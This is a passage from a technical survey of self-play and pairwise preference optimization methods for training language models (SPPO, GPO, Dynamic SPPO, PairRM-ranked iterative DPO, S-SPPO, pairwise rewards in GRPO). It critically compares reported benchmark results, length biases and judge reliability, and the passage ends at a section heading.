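- Self-play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues developed independently, gives the win rate as a reward to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its experiments were on robotics and game tasks, not language models.
- Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another, which cancels log Z exactly. It then fits the difference in win rates with a cross-entropy loss. Its practical version uses repeated DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and some GPT-4 responses in the training data.
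- REBEL also cancels log Z by subtraction but keeps the squared error.

Subtraction avoids the rough constant, but it brings back DPO's weakness, since only the gap between the two responses matters.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) also trains through no-regret learning, a family of methods, including multiplicative weights, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Huang and colleagues group INPO with SPPO because both seek the equilibrium of a game whose preference model stays fixed throughout training.

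### Log-odds instead of probabilities

General Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed together with GPM, keeps SPPO's squared error but replaces the win rate with the average log-odds score against the sampled responses:

loss = [ log( new policy(y) / old policy(y) ) − average log-odds(y) / β ]²

The constant is now zero because a policy's average log-odds against itself is zero. GPO rewards decisive wins more strongly than SPPO does. Raising a win probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the SPPO target by less than a quarter, from 0.40η to 0.49η, but more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.20 to 4.60.

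If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average log-odds is the response's reward minus the old policy's average reward. Shi and colleagues point out that the log-odds game then has the same objective as ordinary RLHF. Each exact GPO round would multiply the old probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescale them, so three rounds would equal one round with a third of the KL penalty.

Log-odds payoffs also change the equilibrium weights in a cycle. In the example, the margins that set the weights of C, A and B are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 with probability payoffs, and 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 with log-odds payoffs.

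| Preferences in the cycle | Weight of C, probabilities | Weight of C, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.99, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The log-odds equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of one half. In the first row, a policy that always writes B beats it 52% of the time. The second row shows a greater practical risk. If a preference model outputs 0.99 when the true value is 0.9, the log-odds equilibrium shifts about three times as far.

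### Did a cyclic preference model help?

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and with GPO, using either a scalar reward model or a GPM as the oracle. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares their responses with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts the raw win rate for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. The table gives third-round results with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Lengths are in characters, although Zhang and colleagues label them as tokens.

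| Oracle size and algorithm | Raw win rate, scalar | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, scalar | Length-controlled, GPM | Length, scalar | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 1,969 | 3,249 |

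GPM raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled rate in every row. Over all three rounds, it had the higher raw rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled rate in only two, both in the first round. Its policies also wrote longer responses in all 12.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. If so, the length correction would penalise a real improvement. But GPM may have learned to favour length itself, and self-play would amplify that bias because each round compares responses from a policy that has already grown wordier. The last row seems to fit the second explanation better. Between rounds two and three, responses from the policy trained with GPM grew from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, while its raw win rate fell from 42.80% to 41.54%. The third-round policy scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers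 in two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, below the untrained model's 8.03. After the third round, policies trained with GPM outscored those trained with the scalar model on MT-Bench in only one of the four settings.

To control response length, Zhang and colleagues tried dividing each response's log-ratio by its length. After one round with the 2-billion-parameter oracles and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were almost equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for the scalar model. Ordinary GPO had reached 55.66% with GPM and 53.15% with the scalar model at the same stage with the same judge, and its responses were slightly shorter.

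In the same results, GPO outperformed SPPO in the first two rounds with every oracle, on both win rates. In the third round it stayed ahead with the 2-billion-parameter oracles but fell behind with the 8-billion-parameter ones, so the statement by Zhang and colleagues that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO needs qualification. GPO seems to improve the policy faster at first and then to overshoot.

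### Dynamic SPPO

Huang and colleagues used HRC as the oracle, which let them change the balance between its scalar reward and its vector score during training. In round t, Dynamic SPPO uses the score

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × reward difference + (1 − λ/√t) × vector score

With λ = 1, the usual setting, the weights over three rounds are:

| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the vector score |
|---|---|---|
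| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The idea comes from curriculum learning, which presents easier material first. The policy should learn general quality from the reward before finer, possibly cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that, because both weights approach 1, the average policy still converges to the equilibrium of the full preference model at the same 1/√T rate as SPPO. After three rounds, however, the weights are still far from 1, and the first round is SPPO with a doubled scalar reward.

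Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with oracles built on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4-Turbo judged Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. These are the third-round results:

| Oracle base | Oracle and algorithm | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Scalar, SPPO | 40.08% | 41.78% | 2,049 | 40.9% | 8.08 |
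| Gemma | GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 43.16% | 2,168 | 42.1% | 7.70 |
| Gemma | HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 46.99% | 2,191 | 43.6% | 8.11 |
| Gemma | HRC, Dynamic SPPO | 44.75% | 46.93% | 2,111 | 46.8% | 8.24 |
| Llama | Scalar, SPPO | 40.56% | 43.97% | 2,165 | 43.7% | 7.99 |
| Llama | GPM, SPPO | 41.14% | 45.36% | 2,210 | 41.2% | 7.55 |
| Llama | HRC, SPPO | 40.62% | 46.30% | 2,245 | 44.6% | 8.21 |
| Llama | HRC, Dynamic SPPO | 41.90% | 44.79% | 2,171 | 44.7% | 7.86 |

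Unlike in the earlier experiment, GPM slightly beat the scalar model on the length-controlled win rate, and its responses were only 2% to 6% longer. The scaling constant τ may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues may not have used it for their scalar model. A model with more extreme probabilities pushes the policy harder in each round, including towards longer responses. But the two experiments also started from different policies, so the scaling may not be the cause.

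With the Gemma oracles, the full method beat the scalar baseline on every measure, by almost five points on the length-controlled rate. With the Llama oracles, its lead was only 1.3 points, and it did worse than the baseline on MT-Bench. A single win rate measured on 805 prompts has a sampling standard error of up to about 1.7 points. Comparing policies on the same prompts is more precise, but Huang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much results vary from run to run.

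Much of the schedule's benefit on AlpacaEval came with shorter responses. Compared with ordinary SPPO on the same HRC oracle, Dynamic SPPO left the raw win rate unchanged with Gemma and lowered it by 1.5 points with Llama. The responses were 3% to 4% shorter, and the length-controlled win rate rose by 1.75 points with Gemma and 1.28 with Llama. On Arena-Hard, Dynamic SPPO gained 3.2 points with the Gemma oracle, which is better evidence of improved quality, but only 0.1 points with Llama.

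Huang and colleagues also varied λ with the Llama oracle, and these runs provide more evidence about the value of the vector score. The last two columns of the table below give the vector score's weight in the first and third rounds.

| λ | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 | Vector weight, round 1 | Vector weight, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 37.27% | 3.00 | 2.15 |
| −1 | 38.66% | 2.00 | 1.58 |
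| 0 (ordinary SPPO) | 40.62% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 40.85% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 41.90% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 40.15% | −1.00 | −0.15 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy should learn from the reward first. But a positive λ also reduces the total weight on the vector score, and that reduction alone may explain the improvement. A run with constant weights of 1.76 and 0.24, the averages for λ = 1, would distinguish between the two explanations, but they don't report one.

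The strongest evidence is in the last row, where λ = 2 gives the vector score a negative weight in all three rounds, so training rewards the opposite of what that score favors. The policy still came within half a point of ordinary SPPO. If the vector score held important information about people's preferences, reversing it should have hurt the policy more, even with the larger weight on the reward.

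The method also worked on a stronger policy, a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B, using the oracles built on Gemma-2B. The length-controlled win rate rose from 38.38% to 52.20% with HRC and Dynamic SPPO, and to 48.79% with the scalar model and SPPO. This test changed the oracle and the schedule together and included no GPM, so it can't show which change helped.

### Model judges as the yardstick

All of these benchmark scores come from OpenAI models acting as judges. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4o-mini, GPM's third-round lead over the scalar model in raw win rate, with the 8-billion-parameter oracle and SPPO, grew from 0.7 to 5.0 points. With both judges, GPM's length-controlled win rate was lower than the scalar model's in all four settings.

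Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini as judges to compare three pairings of preference model and algorithm: the scalar model with SPPO, GPM with SPPO, and HRC with Dynamic SPPO. All three pairings used the Llama oracles. Every judge ranked HRC first, GPM second and the scalar model last. HRC's lead over the scalar model ranged from 0.9 points with GPT-4.1 to 3.1 with GPT-5-mini. The agreement makes the ranking more credible, but the judges are related models and may share a bias.

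They also had one person compare 500 pairs of AlpacaEval responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with this person on 442 pairs, or 88%. The judge favoured one side in 55.8% of pairs, and the person favoured it in 54.6%. That 1.2-point difference is about as large as the full method's lead over the scalar baseline with the Llama oracles. The judge is accurate enough to detect the large improvement over the untrained policy, but not to determine which oracle people would prefer when the gap is a point or two. Neither group had people compare the trained policies' responses with each other. Doing so would also show whether readers wanted the extra length.

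## A small ranker as the judge in repeated preference training

PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, compared with 2 to 8 billion for the preference models in the self-play experiments of Zhang et al. and Huang et al. But in 2024 several groups used PairRM to choose training data for policies almost 20 times its size.

### The training loop

Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* is a chat model trained this way. The company started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has 7 billion parameters, and went through these steps three times:

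1. The policy writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. PairRM compares the responses to each prompt and ranks them.
3. DPO trains the policy with the top response as the chosen one and the bottom response as the rejected one.
4. The updated policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

The prompts came from UltraFeedback. Snorkel AI ignored the responses in that dataset, so the policy learned only from its own text.

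Wu and colleagues followed this recipe in their SPPO experiments. They ranked the five responses to each prompt by averaging each one's PairRM scores against all five, including itself. Five responses make ten pairs, so scoring each pair in both orders takes 20 PairRM runs per prompt, or 400,000 per round.

Averaging removes any cycle from the training data. In an earlier example, A beats B by 1.8 in log-odds, B beats C by 1.2, and C beats A by 0.3. A has the highest average and C the lowest, so DPO would train the policy to favour A over C, even though C beats A when the two are compared directly. The training loop therefore uses PairRM much as it would use a scalar reward model.

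### Scores against GPT-4-Turbo

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the raw win rate of Snorkel AI's policy against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 14.72% to 30.22%, which put the policy third on the leaderboard in early 2024. When the policy generated 16 responses and PairRM selected one, the win rate rose to 34.86%.

Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with SPPO and ran their own versions of repeated DPO and IPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) pulls the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps widening it. All three methods used the same set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Lengths are in characters.

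| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 |
| Snorkel AI's DPO, round 3 | 26.39% | 30.22% | 2,736 |
| DPO, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 23.81%, 24.23%, 22.30% | 20.44%, 24.46%, 23.39% | 1,723, 2,028, 2,189 |
| IPO, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 23.78%, 21.08%, 20.06% | 20.77%, 23.38%, 22.47% | 1,693, 2,660, 2,760 |
| SPPO, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 24.79%, 26.89%, 28.53% | 23.51%, 27.62%, 31.02% | 1,855, 2,019, 2,163 |
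| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 22.92% | 22.57% | 1,899 |
| Llama-3-8B with SPPO, round 3 | 38.77% | 39.85% | 2,066 |

SPPO was the only one of the three methods that improved in every round. Its lead over DPO depends on which DPO run it is compared with. Snorkel AI's DPO policy scored four points higher than Wu and colleagues' after three rounds of nearly the same recipe. SPPO beat Snorkel AI's policy by 2.1 points on the length-controlled rate, 0.8 on the raw rate and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, and the two scored about the same on MT-Bench (7.59 and 7.58).

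A single round of training could also produce large gains. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and needs no reference policy. The paper's experiments started from the same Mistral model, sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt, labelled them with PairRM and trained once. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.8%, about the same as Snorkel AI got from three rounds, and SimPO reached 32.1%, higher than SPPO. The paper tuned the settings of every method thoroughly, which may explain much of the difference.

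These are all 2024 results on a benchmark where a GPT-4 model is both the opponent and the judge. Llama-3-8B trained with SPPO ranked above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (38.8% against 35.3%), but this probably reflects the judge's preference for certain styles and levels of detail more than greater ability.

### How a small ranker can improve a larger policy

Snorkel AI assumes that building a model to rank responses is easier than collecting high-quality long responses written by people. The policy already produces good responses some of the time, so PairRM only has to rank them above the others. Training then makes them more frequent.

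PairRM doesn't have to be very accurate on single pairs. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and each PairRM score is the true difference in quality plus an independent random error. If the errors are so large that PairRM picks the better of two random responses only 60% of the time, averaging over five responses raises this to about 65%. The loop then keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which usually differ more than a random pair, and the highest-scoring one is truly better about 79% of the time.

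The remaining random errors largely cancel over 20,000 prompts, but consistent errors don't. If PairRM favours a confident tone, for example, a confident response gains in all four of its comparisons, and training pushes the policy toward that tone on every prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested how much averaging matters when estimating win rates for the chosen pair. They still used all five responses to pick the best and worst, but estimated the win rates of those two only from their comparison with each other. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate was 28.26%, compared with 28.53% with the full average, so averaging hardly mattered at this step. The experiment didn't test how much it matters for picking the pair.

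The simpler version also produced shorter responses (1,961 characters against 2,163). One possible reason is that its estimated win rates can't exceed 0.75, compared with 0.9 for the full average, so it pushes the policy less.

### When the PairRM score rises and other scores fall

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the trained policies with each other. By that measure, every method improved in every round, and IPO's third-round policy beat SPPO's. But with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, IPO's length-controlled win rate was only 20.06%, compared with 28.53% for SPPO. IPO's policy had apparently learned to exploit PairRM's errors, a problem called over-optimization.

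The comparison may be somewhat unfair to IPO, because Wu and colleagues chose each method's settings by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. This favours the settings that exploit PairRM most, and using another judge might have led them to better settings for IPO.

DPO and IPO scores also fell on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages results from six tests with known answers. The largest drops were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

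| Method | Leaderboard average, rounds 1, 2, 3 | GSM8K, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 65.74 | 41.93 |
| DPO | 65.62, 65.38, 64.52 | 40.33, 39.95, 32.30 |
| IPO | 66.52, 64.66, 64.72 | 43.75, 39.20, 37.45 |
| SPPO | 66.67, 66.75, 66.40 | 43.82, 44.35, 42.68 |

SPPO stayed above the untrained model, although it also declined in the third round. The average can be misleading, as with Snorkel AI's policy, whose average rose to 66.31 while its GSM8K score fell to 36.77.

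PairRM's errors probably aren't the main cause of the losses in mathematics. In the *SimPO* experiments, DPO with PairRM's labels lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.69 to 49.81. With labels from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, the score still fell to 54.51.

The choice of loss made a bigger difference. Four of the nine methods in *SimPO* add a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. With PairRM's labels, these four scored between 64.6 and 67.4 on GSM8K, while the five without the term scored between 43.9 and 58.2. But the four gained less on AlpacaEval, with length-controlled win rates of 27% to 31%, compared with 33% to 45% for the others. The term seems to limit how far the policy moves.

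Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimize, because PairRM could still pick out better responses from the trained policy. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 responses raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points for the Mistral model before SPPO and by 3.6 points after three rounds of it. This is reasonable evidence that PairRM's rankings were still useful at that stage. The same test on IPO's third-round policy would be more revealing, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

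More rounds of SPPO may not help. *RSPO* (2025) replicated SPPO and continued past the third round. Between rounds three and five, the length-controlled win rate fell from 29.17% to 27.93%, while the raw win rate rose from 29.75% to 30.11% and responses grew from 2,051 to 2,301 characters.

### Where the extra length comes from

Responses from Snorkel AI's policy were 63% longer than the original Mistral model's. The company acknowledges that GPT-4-Turbo favours longer responses, that PairRM may do so too, and that this may have helped its leaderboard position. Wu and colleagues also attribute IPO's high PairRM scores to a length bias in PairRM.

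The best-of-16 results don't fit a strong bias toward longer responses. When PairRM chose among the untrained model's responses, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, while the model's ordinary responses averaged 1,676. With Snorkel AI's policy, the choices were also slightly shorter, and with SPPO's third-round policy, the lengths were almost equal. PairRM may still favour longer responses in some other length range, or when it compares responses from policies with different styles.

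The loss alone can lengthen responses. In *SimPO*, policies trained from the same Mistral model with PairRM's labels produced responses averaging between 1,784 and 3,245 characters, depending on the method. The paper explains that DPO doesn't adjust for length, so responses with more tokens produce larger updates. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) also found that DPO lengthened responses without PairRM, by 15% to 64% on three datasets. It reports that a reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than a smaller one, so a larger ranker wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

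Repeated rounds can amplify a length bias. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) counters this by subtracting a length penalty from the policy's own DPO reward before using it to choose training pairs. Chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones without the penalty and 21 characters shorter with it. One could subtract the same penalty from PairRM's average scores.

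### Long texts and unfamiliar prompts

At about four characters per token, the average response from Snorkel AI's policy has some 680 tokens. This exceeds PairRM's nominal limit of 412, but the response still fits when the prompt is short. When a response doesn't fit, DPO still trains on all of it, including the part left out of PairRM's input, so training can make an error near the end more likely. No one seems to have measured how often this happened in these experiments.

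Length also limits the data for training such a ranker. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a PairRM-style model and a scalar model to label data for a stronger policy. The length filter removed more training pairs for the PairRM-style model than for the scalar model, because the PairRM-style input contains both responses.

The experiments also tested PairRM under favourable conditions. All the prompts came from UltraFeedback, one of the six datasets on which LLM-Blender trained PairRM, so it had probably seen many of them before, with responses from other models.

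PairRM's accuracy on the Auto-J test pairs ranges from 52.8% for exam questions to 62.5% for language-processing tasks. It slightly beats GPT-4 on the exam questions but trails it by about 5 points on creative writing and by more on code. Snorkel AI advises most businesses to build a specialised ranker with their own experts, and used PairRM only because AlpacaEval tests general instructions. It bases this advice on experience and gives no measurements.

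### Softer targets for similar responses

In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept PairRM as the judge but changed how SPPO uses its outputs. They found that PairRM often gives extreme win probabilities even when the two training responses mean nearly the same thing. SPPO then strongly pushes the policy to make one response more likely and the other less likely.

Their method measures the similarity S of the two responses with a small text encoder and moves each win rate w towards one half:

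calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (w − 1/2)

If two responses have a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, which lowers the target log-ratio from 400 to 40 at SPPO's usual step size of 1,000. A second term in the loss pushes the policy's internal vectors for the two responses apart so that training doesn't make them indistinguishable.

The table shows third-round results. The two AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates from two versions of the GPT-4 judge.

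| Policy and method | AlpacaEval, older judge | AlpacaEval, newer judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 28.53% | 34.90% | 7.59 | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | 30.84% | 36.13% | 7.66 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 38.77% | 44.79% | 7.93 | 29.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO | 40.95% | 47.46% | 8.22 | 31.5% |

S-SPPO leads every comparison, but by small margins. Evaluating the same Llama policy with the newer judge raised SPPO's score by six points, more than twice S-SPPO's largest lead, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same judge. S-SPPO's responses were also slightly longer than SPPO's.

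The evidence that ordinary SPPO becomes unstable is weaker. Chen and colleagues report a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard with Llama, where SPPO's score fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over three rounds. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two points, which is larger than the drop.

With Llama and the newer judge, softening the targets alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.79% to 46.16%, adding the second term alone raised it to 45.20%, and doing both raised it to 47.46%. Softening also makes the targets smaller on average, which resembles using a smaller step size. The ablation has no run that shrinks all the targets equally, so it doesn't show that similarity is the right basis for deciding how much to soften each target.

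Some of the overconfidence may arise because SPPO and S-SPPO turn PairRM's scores into probabilities by applying σ to the score difference. If LLM-Blender trained PairRM with PairRanker's loss, that difference is about twice the log-odds. Halving the difference before applying σ would be a simpler correction, but neither paper reports trying it.

Responses with similar meanings can differ in quality. Two history answers that differ only in the year, or two proofs that differ in one sign, can have almost identical text embeddings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mathematics and code. They point out that their method can only weaken an update, not reverse it, and GSM8K scores were slightly higher with S-SPPO than with SPPO. But the original reason for reading both responses together was to catch small, decisive differences, and S-SPPO gives these the least weight.

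### A larger scalar model in PairRM's place

*SimPO*'s later experiments replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a scalar reward model built on Llama-3-8B. Both versions started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate, PairRM | Length-controlled win rate, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
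| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

All nine methods in the paper had higher length-controlled win rates with ArmoRM than with PairRM, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. Switching from PairRM to ArmoRM raised DPO's win rate by 7.9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO with PairRM's labels raised it by only 4.4. ArmoRM can't represent cyclic preferences, but the training loop averages them out anyway. The comparison doesn't show that scalar models are better rankers in general, because ArmoRM is about 20 times larger than PairRM and was trained on different data.

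Chen and colleagues defend PairRM because it saves computation. One round of S-SPPO takes about 66 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, including 49 minutes to generate and compare the responses, and using a judge with 100 billion parameters for every pair would take far too much computation. PairRM saves less when compared with a scalar model such as ArmoRM, which needs only five runs per prompt, while PairRM needs 20. With a 200-token prompt and 500-token responses, PairRM processes 24,000 tokens per prompt and ArmoRM processes 3,500, so ArmoRM needs only about three times as much computation despite being 20 times larger.

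## Using pairwise verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning

The training loops in the last two sections collect verdicts on thousands of prompts and then train on them. Online reinforcement learning instead updates the policy at every step on responses it has just generated, and each response needs its own reward. A pairwise model gives a number for each pair, so developers have to convert its verdicts into rewards for individual responses.

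Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of N responses. Once each has a reward r, GRPO computes its advantage:

advantage = ( r − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

### From verdicts to rewards

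One conversion compares every response with a fixed reference y*, chosen before training:

r(y) = P(y beats y*)

Another draws the reference z at random from the same group:

r(y) = P(y beats z)

A close alternative uses the policy's greedy response, which it writes by always choosing the most probable token. *RRC* (2026) describes this as the typical method for judges built on generative models. The third conversion averages over the rest of the group:

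r(y_i) = ( 1 / (N − 1) ) × sum over j ≠ i of P(y_i beats y_j)

| Compared with | Comparisons for N responses | For N = 16 | As the policy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference | N | 16 | Rewards approach 1 and their differences shrink |
| The current greedy response | N | 16 | The reference improves too |
| One response from the group | N − 1 | 15 | The reference improves too |
| All others in the group | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | The average reward stays at 0.5 |

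Judging both orders doubles these numbers.

A fixed reference becomes less useful once the policy's responses are much better than it. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward is the probability of beating the reference, and two responses differ by 1 in log-odds. If the weaker one ties with the reference, their rewards are 0.50 and 0.73. If the weaker one is ahead of the reference by 4 in log-odds, the rewards are 0.982 and 0.993. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which restores the size of this gap but also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge outputs only a winner and every response beats the reference, all the rewards are the same and the policy learns nothing.

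### A reward that moves with the policy

Averaging the verdicts within a group estimates each response's win rate against the current policy, the same quantity that SPPO trains on. The same response's reward therefore changes when the policy does. In the four-candidate table used earlier to compare ranking rules, C's mean win probability is 0.65. If the policy stops generating D, which C beats easily, C's reward falls to 0.50 and its advantage to zero.

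GRPO makes any reward relative to the group by subtracting the group's mean. Adding or removing a response still doesn't change how a scalar model ranks the others, but it can change their order by win rate, as in the earlier example where adding a second copy of D put C ahead of A.

The average reward can't show whether the model is improving, because every win is another response's loss. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses training rewards only to check that the computation works, and measures progress on a separate benchmark.

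*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses GRPO when each response is rewarded by its win rate against the others in its group. No policy can raise the average win rate within a group, so the exact gradient of that average is zero. GRPO still changes the policy, because its update doesn't account for how making a good response more likely lowers the rewards of its competitors. The policy is effectively playing against itself, so it can go in circles when preferences form a cycle. If a developer adds win rates to an ordinary reward, GRPO gives the win rates N/(N − 1) times their intended relative weight, where N is the number of responses in the group. With eight responses, that is 14% too much.

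### Pairwise-RL and the fixed reference

Pairwise-RL, the ByteDance method, rewards each response with its probability of beating a reference response, averaged over both orders of presenting the two. To get the reference, which they call the "ground truth", Xu, Zuo and colleagues sample several responses from the starting model and keep the one that a scalar reward model scores highest.

The policy is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text written so far. The reward also depends on the reference, which the policy never receives. In tests with a smaller model, giving the value model the reference as input improved results on five of six skills.

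The main experiment compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary PPO for training an in-house model with 70 billion parameters. The pairwise judge was 3.7 points more accurate than the scalar reward model on pairs like its training data and 3.5 points more accurate on unfamiliar prompts. The overall score on internal tests was 52.3 with Pairwise-RL and 50.9 with PPO. Pairwise-RL also did better on six of eight public benchmarks, with the largest gains on KOR-Bench reasoning problems (54.2 against 50.2) and graduate-level science questions (55.1 against 52.1). It did slightly worse on coding (45.9 against 47.4).

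Xu, Zuo and colleagues also varied the reference with the smaller model:

| Reference | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

They argue that a better reference leaves the policy more room to improve, until the scalar model starts choosing responses that only look good. They attribute the poor result with a random response as the reference to its uneven quality, which changes what a given reward means from prompt to prompt. The trend from best-of-5 to best-of-30 fits the argument, but they report no repeated runs, so the half-point decline afterwards may be chance.

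### Writing-Zero and the reference from the same group

Jia and colleagues' algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks a random response from each new group as the reference. They considered using a good response from an earlier round, but found that the policy soon overtook it. A response gets +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

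This works because, without ties, a response has an even chance of beating another from the same policy, so the expected advantage is zero. An unusually strong or weak reference can still give nearly every response the same advantage. BRPO therefore skips a prompt when too many verdicts agree (at least 13 in a group of 16).

Jia and colleagues trained the Writing-Zero policy from Qwen3-32B-Base, without supervised fine-tuning, on unlabelled, mainly Chinese writing requests. The baseline used GRPO with a scalar reward model. They ran both methods again from a model already fine-tuned for writing and called the BRPO version Writing-R1. Their own test has 211 requests. A separate reward model scores the responses, and they report that its scores agree well with human judgments. WritingBench is a public benchmark.

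| Starting model and training | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, pairwise judge and BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, pairwise judge and BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. Jia and colleagues discount the baseline's score of 8.87 because its responses had degenerated into largely unreadable text, which WritingBench did not penalise. In a human comparison on 166 requests, Writing-R1 won 28, lost 18 and tied 120 against the fine-tuned model trained with the scalar reward, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

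The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model on both of the developers' writing test sets (57.5% against 64.7%, and 54.8% against 62.8%). Accuracy on fixed pairs therefore didn't predict which reward would train the better policy.

### Rubric-ARM and the greedy reference

Xu, Liu and colleagues trained Rubric-ARM as two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes criteria for a prompt and a judge that applies them to two responses. They updated the models in turn with reinforcement learning, rewarding each when the final verdict matched the known preference. They trained the judge first because early changes in the criteria would otherwise have given it an unstable target. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

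To train a policy, Rubric-ARM compares each response with the policy's current greedy response, presenting the pair in both orders. The reward is 1 if the response wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither. Xu, Liu and colleagues used this reward with GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their average score covers AlpacaEval and two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench.

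| Training | Average | IFBench | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with RM-R1 | 52.3 | 30.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| GRPO with Rubric-ARM | 55.4 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

RM-R1 is also a pairwise judge, so these runs don't test pairwise rewards against scalar ones. Training with Rubric-ARM raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 22.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 8.6, which suggests that much of the raw gain came from longer responses. Online training added little over repeated DPO with Rubric-ARM's verdicts, which would average 54.7 on the same benchmarks.

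### Rewards from tournaments

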